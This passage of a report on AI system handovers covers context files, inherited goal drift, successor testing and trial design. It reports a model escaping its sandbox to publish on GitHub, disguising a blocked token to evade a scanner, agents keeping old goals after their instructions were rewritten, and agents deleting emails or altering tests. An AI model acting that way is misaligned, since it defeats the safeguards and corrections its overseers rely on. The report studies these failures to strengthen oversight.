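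One result in Khatri's study is closer to a handover of known failures. A project's file contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by about a quarter. This result comes from a handful of tasks, Khatri found it only by looking through the data afterwards, and Codex was no faster with the file. But it is plausible, since an agent cannot tell how slow the tests are by reading the code.

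These studies measure whether an agent finishes a programming task, but the main reason to tell an agent about a payment cap is to keep the cap in place. An agent that removed the cap might still pass every test of its code. It is therefore not yet known whether context files stop agents from breaking limits they could not have worked out themselves. The best guide so far is that agents usually follow specific instructions.

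On this evidence, the insurer should keep its file short: "Do not raise the payment cap above 200 an hour. The fraud check missed 11% of fraudulent claims at 300. Ask the head of claims operations before changing it." The second sentence covers cases that the first does not, such as an agent that plans to speed up the fraud check without raising the cap. Someone also has to be responsible for updating the file, because an agent may follow an outdated instruction as readily as a current one.

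### Inheriting another agent's goal

An agent that receives its predecessor's full history should at least have the rules, but it may also adopt the predecessor's mistakes. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, then sent it news and investor messages that pushed it towards the other goal. Every agent they tested drifted to some extent, but less when the instructions stated the goal strongly.

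Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and added a change of agent. They measured drift from the agent's holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that conflict with it) / total budget

If an agent has invested its whole budget, with a quarter in conflicting shares, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25. A drift of 0 means the agent follows the goal completely, and 1 means it has abandoned the goal.

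Over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon the profit goal, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted noticeably. The researchers then gave the other models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before answering usually recognised the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered.

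In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions at first and switch to profit once it had passed a certain threshold. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund through the 32-round first phase and for ten rounds after it, and then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten rounds. Most of the others understood that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Human successors can make the same mistake if they follow the current goal in their own decisions but leave old settings unchanged.

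Changing an agent's written goal may not change its behaviour. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. A new owner who edits an agent's instructions but leaves its history in place could therefore find it still pursuing the old goal.

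The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. The simulation pressured agents to treat the sickest patients first. The measure counted that arguably better decision as drift because it tracks whether a successor keeps its inherited goal, not whether the goal is good.

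The researchers ran each investment experiment about ten times, and the histories came from a model much weaker than those in use today. Newer models may well resist the influence of a bad history better, but the models in this study also looked safe until they received one. Testing a new model on its own would therefore not show how it would behave after taking over another agent's work.

If the insurer replaced the model behind its payment agent, the registry might still list the same agent and sponsor, and nobody would treat the change as a handover. The new model might also read months of notes in which its predecessor put speed ahead of catching fraud. It would be safer for the sponsor to write a fresh statement of the goal and limits for the new model to start with, and for someone to check the settings it inherits against that statement. The insurer should also enforce the cap in the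 payment software, where the agent cannot change it, because Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes deleted emails even after the researchers repeated the instruction.

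## How can one test whether a handover worked?

The insurer could check its handover by confirming that the decision records, runbook and safety case exist, that someone has updated them this year, and that the new operator has signed for them. An auditor could do this in an afternoon, but would not learn whether the new operator had understood the files or would act on them. The files may also lack the content their names suggest. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at the telecoms company ZTE that reviewed its own work against 12 files of rules. Seven of the files were empty, and the system treated each empty file as a pass.

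The alternative is to test what the successor can do. Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the people taking over must explain what their knowledge covers, apply it to a case and name the open questions. They have not tried this, and they warn that an assessor may mistake a rehearsed answer for understanding.

### Five tests of a successor

The tests below run from the cheapest to the most expensive. The examples use the insurer's invented figures.

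| Test | Task for the new operator | Good answer | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the purpose and limits | What is the system for, and what must it never do? | It pays valid claims promptly. It must never pay a claim that is still under review | People can recite this without understanding it |
| Explain a control | Why is there a payment cap? | The fraud check misses more fraud when rushed | Other things that depend on the cap |
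| Predict the effect of a change | What would happen at 250 payments an hour? | Reviewers would have too little time. Nobody knows how much fraud the check would miss | Changes that nobody thought to ask about |
| Diagnose a planted fault | Find out why a test copy of the system is missing more fraud | The intake agent's summaries now leave out contradictions in customers' accounts | Faults that appear only in the live system |
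| Run the system while the old team only watches | Take charge for two weeks | The operator handles whatever comes up without help | Rare faults, which may not occur in two weeks |

The question about 250 payments is useful because part of the right answer is that nobody knows. An operator who confidently gives a figure for missed fraud has probably not read the record of the trial. The test should also include a question about a harmless change, such as new wording in the letter that tells customers about a payment, because otherwise an operator who objects to everything would pass.

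A wrong answer may come from a flaw in the document rather than a mistake by the operator. If two careful readers give the same wrong answer, the outgoing team should probably rewrite the document.

Planting a change can test whether the successor keeps information current. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, suggests that auditors change something that earlier evidence relied on and observe how quickly the system recognises that the evidence no longer applies. The insurer could adapt this to test the new operator instead, by feeding more complicated claims into the test copy and timing how long the operator takes to question the 4% figure for missed fraud. Dykstra presents the measure as an idea and has no data on it.

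### Drills at Google

Google trains its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, with versions of most of these tests. According to Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, new engineers on the Search team work through a checklist before they take responsibility for urgent faults. For example, they have to say which other programs a server cannot run without, and why. As they complete sections, they get permission first to view the system and later to change it. The insurer could likewise let new operators edit the payment cap only after they have explained it.

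Every three months, the Search team deliberately damages a group of servers. Participants first predict how the system will react and explain why, then compare their predictions with what happens. The exercise keeps revealing new bugs because the system handles the damage less well than the engineers expect. A drill can therefore expose mistakes in the experienced team's beliefs as well as gaps in newcomers' knowledge.

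In a weekly role-play called Wheel of Misfortune, one engineer presents a past or imagined outage and two others say what they would do. Some teams finish training with "reverse shadowing", in which the newcomer takes charge of real faults while an experienced engineer diagnoses each one separately, changes nothing, and helps if necessary.

In one popular class, students imagine that the whole Google News team has disappeared on a cruise and have to work out how to keep the service running without them. The insurer could use this exercise before its first operators leave. Their successor might trace a claim through all four agents in a few days and find the cap, but would not find the reason for it. The outgoing operators most need to explain whatever the successor fails to work out.

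Google also runs larger, company-wide drills. According to Google Cloud, these sometimes take down parts of live services, with spare capacity in place to protect customers, and the organisers stop a drill if engineers cannot find the fix quickly.

Google recommends these practices from experience, without a controlled comparison. The chapter's best evidence is an anecdote about a new engineer who asked to work out part of Google Maps for herself and have her colleagues correct her. One colleague, who had been on call for the service for over five years, thought the result was probably more accurate than the talk he would have given.

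### Requalification in nuclear plants

In the United States, Title 10 of the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, requires nuclear reactor operators to keep proving their competence. A licence covers one plant, and nobody can transfer it to a successor. Each operator must pass a practical test every year and a comprehensive written exam in every training cycle of up to two years. The training includes simulated emergencies, and operators must know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

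Plant operators who have worked too few shifts in a quarter must work at least 40 supervised hours on shift before they resume their duties. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift-handover procedures. An AI operator who returns after several months away could reasonably do something similar, since the models and settings may have changed.

Plants mostly run the tests themselves, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch some of them. The inspectors check that examiners notice operators' mistakes and that the simulator behaves like the real plant. They also check what happens to operators who fail, which may include leaving shift duties, retraining and retaking the test. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a failure rate of 50% or more can lead to a wider inspection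 of the plant's training.

A group can pass a test that one of its members would fail alone. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* warned that a simulator exercise designed for whole crews did not ensure that examiners assessed each operator individually. If two people take over the insurer's system, each should explain the cap without the other in the room.

Results from these tests are hard to interpret. NRC figures for 1993 to 1998 list 258 evaluations of plants' requalification programmes, all satisfactory, although inspectors found weaknesses at some sites. Because every evaluation was satisfactory, the ratings cannot be used to identify which plants have better-prepared operators. But individual operators do fail. KNKX, a public radio station in Washington State, reported that the failure rate at the region's only nuclear plant had exceeded 20%, which a company spokesman said was the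 most the regulator allows. None of these figures measures how many accidents the tests prevent.

### Past failures as tests

Operators can turn each known failure mode into a test that later versions of the system must pass. A collection of such tests, called an evaluation suite, is an executable record of past failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company did this with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one task, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to isolate it, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access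 token, a kind of password, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added software to monitor the whole course of its work. The company then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which gives no failure rates.

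OpenAI notes that a replay does not always produce the same misbehaviour, partly because of randomness. An operator therefore has to run this kind of test many times. If a fault appears in one run in ten, the operator needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

Executable records may also work better than written ones when the successor is an AI agent. *Relic* (2026) compared groups of software-building agents that inherited working rules as text, as executable checks, or not at all. The agents' work passed 34.6% of the test cases with text, 41.2% with checks and 25.4% with neither. On cases held back for the final test, text made no difference (11.1% with or without it), while checks raised the pass rate to 25.9%. These last percentages could come from as few as 27 cases, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

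A test suite is useful only if a failed test has consequences. At ZTE, after a change to the system's rules or instructions, the system has to pass tests of its earlier abilities, and a person has to approve the change. In the second round of one series of changes, the share of relevant information that the system found fell from 45% to 43%. The tests detected the drop, and the team went back to the previous version. By the sixth round, the share had reached 93%.

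But a test records a requirement without the reason for it. Suppose the insurer's suite contains the rule "miss no more than 5% of fraudulent claims", and a new version of the fraud model misses 6%. The successor cannot tell from the failed test whether 5% was a legal limit, a careful calculation of costs or a guess. They may reject a version that is better in every other way, or delete the test because it keeps blocking new versions. Deleting it would look like ordinary tidying, as lifting the cap did.

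Dykstra points out that a coding agent may update the tests along with the code, and recommends that whoever proposes a change should not control the tests used to judge it. Some tests should be removed, however. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that 8% to 17% of the tests that language models wrote to protect existing behaviour enforced faulty behaviour.

The insurer could put the reason in the test's failure message: "The head of claims set this limit because losses above 5% cost more than the system saves. See decision 14." It should also require the same approval for deleting a test as for changing the setting the test protects.

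### How much survives several handovers

If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of the information gets through one handover (0.9⁵) and about 21% gets through three (0.9¹⁵). At that rate, a system that changes operators every two years would lose, within six years, nearly four-fifths of what its builders knew.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent. A team with too little time will probably write poor records, neglect to update them and hold a rushed briefing. If the failures all affected the same facts, 90% of the information would survive the first handover. If they never affected the same fact, only 50% would survive. The 59% figure is one possibility within that range.

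Some facts are also easier to pass on than others. Suppose half of the insurer's facts are easy and have a 90% chance of surviving each handover, while the other half are hard and have a 28% chance. The average for one handover is still 59%. After three handovers, 38% of the facts remain, compared with 21% if every fact had a 59% chance, but they include 73% of the easy facts and only 2% of the hard ones. The fourth operator would probably know that the system pays claims but not that a higher cap overloads the reviewers.

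An organisation can measure the conditions in order, which avoids assuming that they are independent. The first operators list 100 facts that a successor will need. Someone counts how many are on record, how many of those are up to date, how many of those reached the successor, and so on. Multiplying the percentages from each stage gives the exact share of facts that got through, and the stage with the lowest percentage most needs work.

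One can partly test a handover by checking whether correct facts survive from one note to the next. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with AI agents playing small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the facts that were right in one note were also right in the next. At that rate, 44% of the correct facts in the first note would still be right seven notes later.

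The notes as a whole did not get worse, however, because the agents could also learn from playing. The share of the rules stated correctly in the notes rose from 30% after the first game to 50% by the fifth, and stayed there. A fact missing from one note had a 14% chance of appearing in the next. At that rate, with 11% of the known facts disappearing each time, gains and losses would balance when the notes contained about 56% of the facts, close to what Liu observed. The simple multiplication therefore overestimates the loss if successors can rediscover facts safely. The insurer's successor could rediscover the reviewers' workload from the work logs, but might rediscover the weakness of the fraud check only by paying fraudulent claims.

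Most of the loss in Liu's experiment came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, in the games where each model had lost most. The games were small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that the effect would be as large in real work. Still, an organisation would be sensible to give its third operator the first operator's records as well as the second's summary of them.

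### Evidence from real changes of AI operators

No published study seems to have compared what successors knew or could do after different kinds of handover in a real change of AI operators. The ZTE study comes closest. It put the workflow, rules and specialist knowledge for a long design process into files outside the AI model, and people who had not written those files then used them in two other areas of work. In one, a team of two took over in four days, and a measure of the stability of the system's designs rose from 50% to 90%. In the other, one person had a system running in seven days.

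ZTE reported these figures itself and had no comparison group, so a capable team might have done as well without the files. The teams also adapted the files to new kinds of work, which is closer to adopting a method than to inheriting a running system. Speed is a poor measure of a handover, because the insurer's new operator could have learned to run the claims system in four days and still lifted the cap.

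### A trial of decision records

A trial could show whether a particular practice helps. Suppose several insurers want to know whether decision records are worth the effort. They build a practice version of the claims system and recruit engineers who have never seen it. They randomly assign each engineer to receive either the runbook, model card and settings alone, or the same materials plus the decision records. All the engineers get the same amount of time to prepare.

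Each engineer then has an hour to diagnose a planted fault. The organisers choose the fault and define a correct diagnosis before the trial starts, and the people who mark the answers do not know which engineers had the records. As a second measure, the engineers decide whether to approve each of several changes, some dangerous and some harmless.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

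n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct diagnoses without and with the records. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. To detect a rise from 50% to 70%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.2² ≈ 90

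The trial therefore needs about 180 engineers, many more than the 23 in Boyd's experiment with datasheets. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 384 engineers in each group.

Giving each engineer several faults to solve would reduce the number of engineers needed, but not proportionally, because an engineer who solves one fault is more likely to solve the next. With four faults each and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, the trial would need about 43 engineers in each group (90 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4).

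The engineers should return six months later to work on a different fault. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a plan for testing whether people learn from AI fact-checkers, also calls for a delay and new questions, so that researchers do not mistake a short-lived effect for a lasting one. Under that plan, people take the later test without the AI's help, but engineers in a handover trial should keep their documents, because remembering that a record exists and finding it is part of their job. If each engineer worked on one fault and a fifth of them failed to return, each group would need to start with about 113 engineers to have 90 left.

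Two further features that Liu recommends for tests of handovers between agents would suit this trial. One is a group that receives nothing from the previous operators, which would show how much people can work out from the system alone. The other is a graded score, because the weaker models in Liu's experiment finished so few games that counting finished games would have hidden most of the loss. In this trial, an engineer who traces the missed fraud to the intake agent but does not find the changed instruction should get partial credit.

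Even a good result would apply only to people who knew they were in a trial and were looking for a fault. The insurer's new operator was not looking for one when he found the cap. To get closer to his situation, the organisers could ask the engineers to reduce the backlog of claims, say nothing about fraud, and count how many raise the cap.
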